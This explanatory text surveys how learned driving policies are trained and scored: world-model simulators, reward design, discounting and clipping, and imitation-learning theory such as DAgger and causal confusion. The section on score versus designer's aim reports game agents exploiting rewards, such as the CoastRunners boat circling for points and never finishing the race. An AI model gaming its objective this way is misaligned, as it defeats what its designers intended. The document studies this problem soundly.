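Wayve, a British company, trained a driving policy on board a car without recordings of human driving. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that received a single camera image and chose a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took over. The network started from random weights and learned to follow the lane along a 250-metre stretch of road in a few attempts.

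Nobody programmed the driving policy to detect lanes, but a conventional controller still had to hold the speed the policy chose. The safety driver also supplied much of the knowledge by deciding what counted as a failure. The experiment showed that a real car can learn lane following by trial and error, but it used only a short stretch of road, so it provides little evidence about driving in traffic or at junctions.

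### Learning from a simulated drive

Goff, Hogan and colleagues work at comma.ai, which develops openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for many production cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), they consider it costly and impractical for a policy to learn from its own actions in the real world, so they used two simulators built from recorded drives and compared them.

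The first reprojects recorded images. It estimates how far away each pixel is, places the pixels in three dimensions, and redraws the scene as the camera would see it from a new position. This improves on PilotNet's flat ground, but Goff and colleagues list several flaws:

- The scene does not react to the car. If the simulated car swerves towards a neighbouring one, its driver carries on as recorded.
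- Errors in the distance estimates distort the picture, and the program must invent whatever was hidden from the original camera.
- Reflections and headlights do not change correctly with the viewpoint, which is especially visible at night.
- The simulated car usually has to stay within four metres of its recorded position. A car travelling at 14 metres per second instead of the recorded 15 reaches that limit in four seconds, so the method is poorly suited to learning speed control.
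- The distortions grow with distance from the recorded position, and the policy can learn to use them as PilotNet did.

To make it harder for the policy to rely on faint traces of the simulator, the researchers added random noise to the image features it receives. The noise limited the features to about 700 bits of information, leaving less room for those traces.

The second simulator is a learned world model that generates the next image from two seconds of past video and the car's next position. The main version had 500 million weights and trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. During training, the model also received a one-second clip from several seconds later in the recording, so it learned to generate video that leads to a known future.

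The same future images provide the steering labels. If the policy lets the simulated car drift half a metre to the right, a hand-written vehicle model that includes delayed steering and wind calculates the new position, and the simulator generates the image from there. The world model also outputs a path from that position to where the human driver was a few seconds later. This path bends left, and the program converts it into the action the policy should have taken. The policy never receives the future images, so it has to learn to predict the correction from the past two seconds of video.

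This is still imitation and uses no reward, but the policy now practises in situations that its own mistakes create. This addresses the main theoretical objection to plain cloning, which is that small errors compound. Goff and colleagues found that without the known future, the planned paths did not steer the car back from a bad position.

Because the world model is given what comes later in the recording, a policy may not experience the full consequences of a mistake in the simulator. In one example, the model turned a traffic light green to match that future. The generated video also understated sideways movement, showing less than half a metre when the researchers commanded a half-metre deviation.

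Three policies were tested in MetaDrive, a separate, conventionally programmed simulator. They were also tested on held-out recordings of human driving, by measuring how far each policy's planned path was from the human's.

| How the policy trained | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recordings alone | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
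| In the reprojection simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| In the learned world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recordings drove by far the worst. MetaDrive draws its own roads, so the other two policies could not have passed by relying on distortions in the simulators they trained in. But the tests covered only lane keeping and lane changes from slightly different starting positions.

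Both simulator-trained policies then went to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. With the world-model policy, the system was engaged for 52% of the distance and 30% of the time, over about 40,000 trips. With the reprojection policy, it was engaged for 48% of the distance and 28% of the time, over about 47,000 trips. These figures show that people found the steering useful enough to leave on, but they don't measure how often it made mistakes. They also imply that cars moved about two and a half times as fast on average with the system on as with it off, so much of the engaged driving was probably on faster roads.

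The learned policy controlled only the steering. The network also produced an acceleration, but a conventional cruise controller set the speed, using radar and a detector for the car ahead. A signal to the network triggered each lane change. The image feature extractor was first trained to predict lane lines, road edges and the position of the car ahead, and its weights then stayed fixed. No rule turned the predicted lane lines into steering, but people had chosen much of what those features had to capture.

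### More data and pretrained models

PilotNet's distance between takeovers grew about fiftyfold while its training set grew from a few hours to millions of frames, but the extra data was not the only cause. Early versions used input images so coarse that a full moon would have been two pixels wide, and the car sometimes swerved at exits that were barely visible in them. Giving distant parts of the road more pixels raised the distance between failures in simulation by about 50%.

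Bojarski and colleagues also plotted performance against the size of the training set, and found that it often rose and then levelled off. When they found and fixed errors, which were often bad labels, performance rose again to a higher plateau. A flat curve therefore didn't show that the network had learned all it could from driving data.

A policy cannot learn about events missing from its recordings, even if the labels are correct. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that more data widens the range of behaviour a policy learns, but that successful manoeuvres are plentiful and dangerous failures are scarce. Some developers add such events from other sources. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (Xiaomi Auto World Model Team, 2026) describes a world model trained on 5.4 million driving samples. The team added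 about 78,000 samples of collisions and other rare physical events from simulators, video generators and public footage. These samples make up about 0.6% of the training set, which also includes robot and general video.

Another approach is to take a network that has already learned from large amounts of images and text and train it further to produce a driving path. The result is called a vision-language-action driver. Its developers hope that general knowledge, such as what a road-works sign means, will help where driving data are scarce. NAVSIM, a test built from recorded drives, grades planned paths using hand-written measures of safety, progress and comfort. Following such a path in a real car still takes a separate controller. In the Xiaomi team's comparison on NAVSIM, two vision-language-action drivers, DriveVLA-W0 and ChainFlow-VLA, score 90.2 and 94.8, and the team's own planner,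 which builds on its video world model, scores 95.3. These scores don't isolate the effect of language training, because the systems differ in many other ways.

### Practice in generated scenes

Post-training means further training of a policy that can already drive. In closed-loop post-training, the policy drives in a simulator and learns from what happens. The simulator may be a learned world model or a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded place. Xiaomi's system, dated November 2026, combines the two. For long simulated drives, it reconstructs the recorded scene from several cameras, keeping moving objects separate, and uses this reconstruction to guide the world model. The world model then fills in appearance and motion that the cameras did not record.

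The Xiaomi team improved an existing end-to-end driving network by post-training it with proximal policy optimisation. The network outputs a path, and a conventional controller and a simple hand-written motion model calculate where the car will go. The world model then generates the next camera images from that position, using a detailed map and the positions of other road users. A hand-written formula rewards progress and penalises collisions, near misses, leaving the road and discomfort. The policy learns from images, but its training also relies on a map and object list, which a raw-video policy does not use.

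The team tested the post-trained policy in 1,000 simulated scenes held out from training. It collided in about four of them (0.4%), compared with 1.2% for the better of two policies without this post-training. Its progress along the road was almost unchanged. In one scene, it slowed down four seconds before a merging car reached its path, while the other policy braked late and hit the car.

These tests used the same kind of simulator as the training, and PilotNet's misleading scores arose the same way. The team reports no road tests of the post-trained policy, but it does report that six versions of its driving model ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real cars, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. This supports using the simulator to choose between models, but it doesn't show that a drop from twelve collisions to four would also occur on the road.

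Zhang and colleagues point out that closed-loop training is also limited by the cost of building simulators and by flaws in reconstructed scenes. Their method avoids simulated driving and teaches the policy which paths to reject. Sampling the policy's own mistakes would have provided few useful examples, because eight paths it produced for the same scene differed by only two centimetres on average. They instead searched a library of about 16,000 paths for ones that stayed within a metre of the human driver's path on average but failed a safety check. They then trained the policy to move its output away from these paths while still imitating the human driver.

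This training step raised the score on a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes to 40.4, about 4% above the best comparable method, without hurting performance on routine scenes. The trained policy needs no safety checker while driving. But training used hand-written rules to identify which paths were failures, so this step could teach the policy only about dangers those rules cover.

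## What the agents are trained to maximise

Training adjusts a network to raise or lower a single number, and people choose how to calculate that number. An Atari agent is trained to raise its discounted return, and a cloned driver to lower its total error against the recorded driver. Someone who writes a reward for driving must decide, among other things, how many metres of progress offset a collision. Researchers use the term "utility function" for a function that scores a whole game or drive.

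### How far ahead rewards count

The discounted return gives successive rewards the weights 1, γ, γ², and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, the horizon is 100 steps, as if the agent counted the next 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest. For an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second, that is about 6.7 seconds.

The weight on a reward falls gradually with its delay. A reward 6.7 seconds away counts for 37% of its value, one 20 seconds away for 5%, and one a minute away for about 0.01%. A 1,000-point reward a minute away therefore adds only about 0.12 points to the value of the current move, so even an agent with perfect estimates would take a single point now instead.

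Researchers usually report the total points scored, without a discount. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that most agents optimise a different objective. Agents with different discounts also have different best policies, and the theory does not determine which is better. Castro recommends that researchers state both the discount used in training and the one used in scoring.

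Another setting changes how much future reward the agent learns to expect after losing a life. Some programs treat a lost life as the end of the game during training, so the Bellman target for that step includes no later rewards, and the agent learns that losing a life forfeits all future reward. Others let play continue with the next life, so the agent learns that it forfeits much less. Castro shows that this choice can greatly affect a deep Q-network's scores, and that popular software libraries have different defaults.

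### Reward clipping

Atari scores vary enormously in size. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives high scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate that suits one game could be useless in the other, so Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training. Any reward above 1 counts as 1, and any below −1 counts as −1:

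r′ = max(−1, min(1, r))

Clipping reduces the rewards for a 10-point target and a 200-point target to 1 each. If the agent has time to hit either three 10-point targets or one 200-point target, it earns a clipped reward of 3 for the small targets and 1 for the large one, although the small ones add only 30 points to the score.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points but counts as 1. In most games, they note, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. They consider this a good rule of thumb for Atari but not for other tasks. A driving reward that took off 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for touching a lane line would treat the two alike after clipping.

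Clipping rewards works in Atari partly because of how the games were designed. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, is a sensible way to play many of the games. Clipping has no effect in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) measured the effect of reward clipping on agents that each learned all 57 games at once. An ordinary IMPALA agent had a median score of about 60% of the human level with clipping and close to 0% without it. A second agent used Pop-Art, a method from van Hasselt and colleagues that continually rescales the training targets to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Its median score was 110% with clipping and 101% without. Much of clipping's benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the training targets in a manageable range, which Pop-Art can do without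 treating all rewards as equal.

Later agents, including Agent57, compress the values instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A typical function turns a value x into roughly √(x + 1) − 1. The small target's 10 becomes 2.3 and the ghost's 1,600 becomes 39, so the ghost still counts for more.

### When the score differs from the designer's aim

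Even an unclipped, undiscounted score may not measure what the designer wants. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

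In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points for reaching the joey, but also for collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that agents prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the joey. Clipping would encourage this by reducing the rewards for a punch and for the rescue to the same value of 1, and discounting would make the rescue worth less because it comes only after a climb.

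### What imitation losses favour

Navigation commands tell a cloned policy which branch of a fork to take, but not which side of an obstacle to pass. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees to the left of an obstacle and half steered 10 degrees to the right, in scenes that the network cannot tell apart. If the network outputs an angle a, its average squared error is

½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100.

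The squared error is 200 if the network copies either group of drivers, but only 100 if it steers straight ahead. Training the network to minimise squared error therefore favours driving into the obstacle, which none of the drivers did.

If half the drivers steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 10 degrees right, the average absolute error of steering at angle a is ½|a + 10| + ½|a − 10|. This equals 10 at every angle from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right, so the middle scores the same as either side. If 60% of the drivers had gone left, the absolute error would be lowest at the median, 10 degrees left, which clears the obstacle, while the squared error would be lowest at the mean, only 2 degrees left.

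Squared error and absolute error weigh rare, large mistakes differently. A hundred errors of 2 degrees add up to a squared error of 400, the same as a single error of 20 degrees. Their absolute errors add up to 200, ten times that of the single error. Squared error therefore pushes the network harder to avoid an occasional large mistake, such as missing a bend, but also to fit a badly labelled frame.

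Other losses let the network represent several possible answers. One method divides the steering range into bins, much as ALVINN did, and has the network output a probability for each. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the bin containing the driver's steering angle. In the obstacle example, the average loss is lowest when the network puts half the probability on each side and none in the middle. The car must then pick one bin, because averaging them would steer it straight ahead again.

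Another method has the network output several candidate paths and counts only the error of the path closest to the driver's. With one candidate on each side of the obstacle, the error is zero. The network also needs to estimate how likely each candidate is, so the car can choose one. If that choice changes from frame to frame, the car may swing from side to side, as ALVINN did at forks.

Like the simpler losses, these compare the network with the driver and ignore what happens next.

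### Rewards for driving

A reward can account only for the consequences its designer includes. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) say a complete measure would need to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They examined ten published driving rewards closely and judged that each left out at least one of these.

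Designers usually score safety with a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Some make the penalty grow with speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that penalising only actual collisions has a weakness, because a drive that narrowly avoids several crashes scores the same as a careful one.

Progress is also hard to define. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always stops halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both the same average, but most passengers would rather have a cancelled trip than be left halfway.

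Many designers try to speed up learning by rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 studies they surveyed, which rewarded habits such as keeping to the lane centre, steering straight or staying in one lane. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a racing game, agents failed to learn the best racing line partly because they were rewarded for staying near the centre of the track.

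Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight studies that used shaped rewards, and none discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward.

The discount matters as well, and its effect depends on how often the policy acts. These horizons follow from settings that Knox and colleagues collected:

| Task | Time between decisions | γ | Effective horizon |
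|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in a simulator | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s |
| Racing video game | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s |
| Roundabout in a simulator | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 40 s |
| Choosing speeds and lanes | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s |

In the town-driving study, the agent lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle. When the collision was two seconds away, that penalty lowered the value of the current action by only about 12 points. Driving at 60 km/h within the speed limit earned 60 points every tenth of a second. A collision also ended the drive, so the agent lost the speed points it would have earned later, but it still had little reason to slow down early for a distant danger.

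### What collision rates the published rewards accept

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, while failing one of the other three is a warning. One check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would rather leave the car parked. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. Three examples show how this happens:

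| Published reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in the same simulator | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Crossing a junction | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The first reward, from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, gives one point per metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it subtracts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, which the car regains by advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash lowers the total reward mainly because the car misses the points for the remaining 500 metres.

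In the first two rows, a safe arrival still earns about twice as much as a crash, so training favours safe driving where it is possible for the policy. The faulty ranking matters when the policy can't drive safely, for example in thick fog, when a careful person might not set out.

The junction reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, so the researchers asked how much risk it tolerates. They looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

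0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The answer is p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward a car scores better by driving than by staying parked even if it crashes about every 110 metres. For the only other reward that passed the first comparison, which is for driving among pedestrians, the limit is about one collision per kilometre. Under the other seven, even a car that crashed halfway through every trip would score better than a parked one.

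For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre. These figures are rough because the researchers had to assume some route lengths and speeds, they ignored discounting, and the human rates count only crashes reported to the police. But errors in these assumptions would have to be very large to close a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

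A practical argument for light penalties is that if a collision is penalised too heavily, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it is better not to move, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training.

Designers seem to choose the weights by trial and error. The researchers learned how eight of the rewards had been designed, and in every case someone had kept adjusting the reward until the agent drove acceptably. This can remove obvious loopholes, but the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm, roads and training time used during the adjustment.

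### Distance, driving scores and post-training

In 2018, Wayve rewarded its agent only for the distance it covered before a human took over, which avoided weighing different quantities against each other. Discounting makes distance covered sooner worth more. Without it, 250 metres at walking pace would earn as much as 250 metres at normal speed. The reward still leaves out comfort and, like PilotNet's autonomy score, counts every takeover equally.

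Knox and colleagues point out that distance per takeover, which California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report, also depends on the safety driver's habits. A cautious safety driver who takes over early shortens the distance between takeovers but may lengthen the distance between collisions.

The CARLA driving score, which researchers use to compare policies in that simulator, combines progress with rule-breaking. In its original form, the score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence:

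driving score = route completion × 0.5^(pedestrians hit) × 0.6^(vehicles hit) × 0.65^(fixed objects hit) × 0.7^(red lights run) × 0.8^(stop signs ignored)

A policy that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 33.6. One that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% scores 40. Most people would rank the policy that stops safely above the one that hits a pedestrian, so the score fails the same kind of comparison that Knox and colleagues applied to rewards.

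NAVSIM's combined score treats collisions more strictly. In its 2024 version, it follows a planned path for four seconds and calculates

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12.

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits a fixed object and 0 if it hits a road user. D is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. P measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1. T is 1 if the car never comes within a short time of a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

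A car that stays safely still when it could have moved scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100, while one that makes full progress but hits a cyclist scores 0. A later version adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping to the 2024 formula.

Some developers now use such scores as rewards in post-training. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action driver from 2025, used NAVSIM's combined score. RAD, another 2025 system, was trained in reconstructed scenes, with penalties for collisions and for deviating from the human driver's recorded position and heading. The penalties for deviating are a form of shaping, since they would also discourage a safe route that the human did not take.

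When the same score serves as both reward and test, a higher result shows that training raised the score, but it is weak evidence of better driving in ways the formula doesn't measure. For example, a policy might learn to create dangers that appear just after NAVSIM's four-second window ends.

### Telling a wrong objective from a badly learned one

If a trained agent behaves badly, either the objective or the learning may be at fault. To help tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return for the run in which the agent behaved badly with the return for the same run after the smallest change that removes the bad behaviour. If the bad run has the higher return, the objective rewards the behaviour, and better training will not remove it. This was true of the CoastRunners boat, which earned more points by circling than people earned by racing. In Kangaroo, whether the objective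 is at fault depends on how many points the agent could collect by punching monkeys in the time a rescue takes.

If the corrected run has the higher return, the agent has failed to learn what the objective rewards. For example, a car trained with CARLA's 2017 reward earns 501 points if it crashes halfway and 1,003 if it arrives safely. The crash is a failure of learning if the car could have arrived safely. But if the car could otherwise only have stayed parked, for 0 points, the reward favoured the crash.

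Of the eight studies with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three reported the return. So in most of them, readers can't tell how much of the bad driving, such as frequent collisions, came from the reward and how much from incomplete learning.

Some failures of learning are visible in training, as the deep Q-network's was in Montezuma's Revenge. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent earns a high return in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. This can happen even when the reward is correct, because pursuing different goals can earn the same return in every situation the agent met in training.

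## Theory: why copying an expert can fail once the policy is in control

A cloned policy can match a driver's recorded actions almost perfectly and still leave the road within a minute. This can happen because its small mistakes compound or because it relies on a shortcut, such as responding to a light on the dashboard.

### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the total penalty for a cloned policy's mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task lasts T steps, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert met. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning all is well.

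Until its first mistake, the policy stays in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that this mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. Afterwards, the policy may face images unlike any in the recordings, and its low error rate on the recordings guarantees nothing. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them. The first mistake could come at any of T steps, so

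extra cost ≤ T × ε × T = εT².

A mistake near the end can affect only the few steps left, so a constant error rate gives at most about half this amount. However, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to tasks in which the extra cost grows with T².

With ε at 0.001 and T at 600 (one minute of driving at ten decisions a second), a policy that corrects each mistake at once averages 0.6 bad steps. If a policy never recovers from its first mistake, that step and every later one are bad, so the probability that step t is bad is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Summing this over 600 steps gives an average of about 149 bad steps, a quarter of the drive. Over two minutes, the averages are 1.2 and about 502 bad steps. An open-loop test would give both policies the same score, because they make equally many errors on recorded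 images.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the whole drive. He also describes a case where the trouble did last, in which a simple linear predictor learned to steer in a racing video game from screenshots. Its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, so it had not just memorised the training set. It still failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recorded driving reduced its failure rate to the level that a different training method reached.

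### DAgger

That method was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner's own mistakes produce:

1. The expert drives, and the program trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives. At each step the expert gives the action they would have taken, which the program records but does not carry out.
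3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

If a policy trained with DAgger steers too close to the edge of the road, the next training set includes the steering the expert would use to recover. In the racing game, DAgger quickly reached nearly zero failures per lap with the same number of labelled examples as ordinary cloning.

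The guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The proof compares handing control to the expert after t steps with handing it over one step later. The later handover adds at most u, and only if the policy errs on the extra step. Over T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most uTε. If the expert needs ten bad steps to bring the car back to the lane centre, the earlier example gives at most 10 × 600 × 0.001 = 6 bad steps instead of 149. If one mistake can send the car over a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

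Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of its policies does about as well in its own situations as the best single policy could do on all the data collected. This does not guarantee a small ε. As Bagnell explains, either the growing training set becomes too hard for any available policy to fit, or DAgger finds a policy that imitates the expert well. The proof also requires a learning method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Theorists have shown that linear predictors and some other simple methods have this property, but have not shown it for deep networks. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well without this property.

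Researchers also used DAgger to train a small drone to fly through dense forest, where it did nearly as well as a human pilot. Some of its crashes happened because it lacked memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another.

On a real road, DAgger needs an expert who can say how to steer while an imperfect policy drives, without feeling the car respond. Ross and colleagues let the expert drive part of the time in early rounds, which reduces the number of pointless or dangerous situations. Comma.ai's learned simulator avoids the problem by calculating the corrections automatically.

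### When longer tasks do no extra harm

Bounds that count single wrong steps can make cloning look worse than it is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a 2024 result that cloning need not get worse on longer tasks if training uses the log loss, −log p, and the policy can learn the expert's action probabilities accurately.

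A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose a learner must choose among a million policies, one of which is exactly the expert's, and each policy always takes the same action in the same situation. The learner picks one that matches the expert at every step of 1,000 recorded drives. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in more than 2% of drives has a chance of less than 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion, of matching the expert in all 1,000. Even if nearly all of the million policies were this bad, the chance that any of them would match the expert in all 1,000 is below 0.2%. The learner's choice therefore almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in at least 98% of drives, however many steps a drive has.

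A mistake in the other 2% of drives could still spoil the whole drive, so the expected loss is at most 0.02T, which grows in proportion to T rather than T². Longer drives are harder to copy, but each recording also contains more examples. The argument fails if none of the available policies matches the expert, for instance because the driver saw something the camera did not record.

### Continuous actions

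A network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the driver exactly. If ε is the fraction of actions that don't match, an output of 2.01 degrees counts as an error when the driver steered 2.00. ε is then close to 1 however well the network has learned, and a bound of εT² is useless.

Simchowitz and colleagues studied how far small numerical errors can push a system off course. They chose systems in which disturbances die away exponentially, both with no control and with the expert in control, and in which the expert's action varies smoothly with the state. Even so, they proved that on some of these tasks, every smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings will have an error in use larger than the achievable error on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding random noise to the actions doesn't help if the noise has the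 same distribution in every state, and neither does replacing cloning with another method that learns only from the recordings.

A small calculation shows how an error can grow this fast. Suppose a driver's steering reduces the car's distance from the lane centre by 5% at each step. If a policy steers the same way but adds an error of one millimetre per step, the car ends up about two centimetres off-centre. If the policy responds slightly wrongly to being off-centre, so that the distance grows by 5% at each step, the same millimetre errors put the car 2.6 metres off-centre after 100 steps. The recorded car was almost always near the centre, where the two policies would steer almost identically.

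The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings aren't enough to tell which system produced them. Taking no action would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well in the recorded situations makes one of the two systems unstable.

More complex policies can avoid this result. A policy with action chunking commits to several actions at a time without using new observations in between. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so the amount of randomness can differ between states. In a simulation of one of the difficult tasks, cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned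 policy, because the system was stable on its own.

Ordinary cloning also avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. ALVINN's shifted camera images provided a similar spread. But in some tasks where the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

These are worst cases built for a proof, and the policy in them observes the state directly instead of through a camera. Exponential growth is possible but not inevitable. In the tests that accompanied the 2024 result, a clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions.

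| Result | Main assumptions | Extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | The policy rarely mismatches the expert in recorded situations | Up to εT² |
| DAgger | The expert labels situations the policy reaches, and one mistake costs at most u | About uTε |
| Log-loss cloning (2024) | The policy can learn the expert's action probabilities accurately | No growth, if the total cost has a fixed scale |
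| Simchowitz and colleagues | Actions are continuous, and the policy is smooth, deterministic and learned only from recordings | Exponential in the worst case |

### The brake light that causes nothing

Extra recordings lower the error rate, but they may not help a policy that relies on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which named this problem causal misidentification, gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same trips. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second brakes properly on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

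The usual notation for this distinction comes from the study of cause and effect. If A is the driver's action and X is what the driver sees, p(A | X) is how often the action accompanies X in the recordings, and p(A | do(X)) is how often the driver would take that action if someone set X by hand. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the difference with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are more likely than others to be ill, but sending somebody to a doctor does not make them ill.

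Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps in every 400, and a dashboard light shows whether the brake was on at the previous step. The light is on for 20 steps, and the driver is still braking in 19 of them, so p(brake | light on) is 95%. If a passenger switched the light on at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as before, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 5%. Cloning fits the 95% probability, but the policy needs the 5% probability once it is in control, because its own braking then turns the light on.

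A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong on these recordings only when braking starts and when it ends. Those are two steps in 400, so the policy is right 99.5% of the time. When it controls a moving car, it never starts to brake, because its previous action was not to brake, and the light stays off. A policy that based its actions on the road ahead and was wrong on 1% of steps would score worse on the recordings but could still stop for a van.

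A network that used both the light and the road could exceed 99.5% accuracy, so training does favor using the road, but only weakly, because doing so affects only one step in 200. Copying the previous action is the inertia problem again, also known as the copycat problem. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, stress that it differs from overfitting, since the policy also predicts well on held-out recordings.

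DAgger can teach a policy not to simply repeat its previous action. When the policy fails to brake for a van, the expert labels each step "brake" while the previous action was "don't brake", so repeating the previous action is wrong on every one of those steps.

### Tests with the previous action on screen

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of such a cue by training pairs of policies on the same demonstrations in Pong and two other Atari games. One policy in each pair received the ordinary screen, and the other received the screen with the previous action shown as a number in the corner. Each policy took two frames at a time as input. The demonstrations came from agents that had already learned the games by reinforcement learning.

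The policy that was shown the number predicted held-out Pong actions better than the one that wasn't, but it scored lower when it played. Across the games and two simpler control tasks, policies given the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. Each pair of policies had the same network design and the same demonstrations, so the extra information probably caused the difference. But the researchers added it deliberately, so the test does not show how often natural images contain an equally misleading cue.

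For evidence from driving, de Haan and colleagues turned to results that Wang and colleagues had published in 2019. Those policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using a view from above, with or without a record of the car's own past positions:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
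| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert's actions. Adding history improved the predictions but more than doubled the interventions. Causal misidentification would produce this pattern, and de Haan and colleagues regard it as strong evidence. But the driving results varied a lot, and the comparison does not directly show that the policy was copying its past actions.

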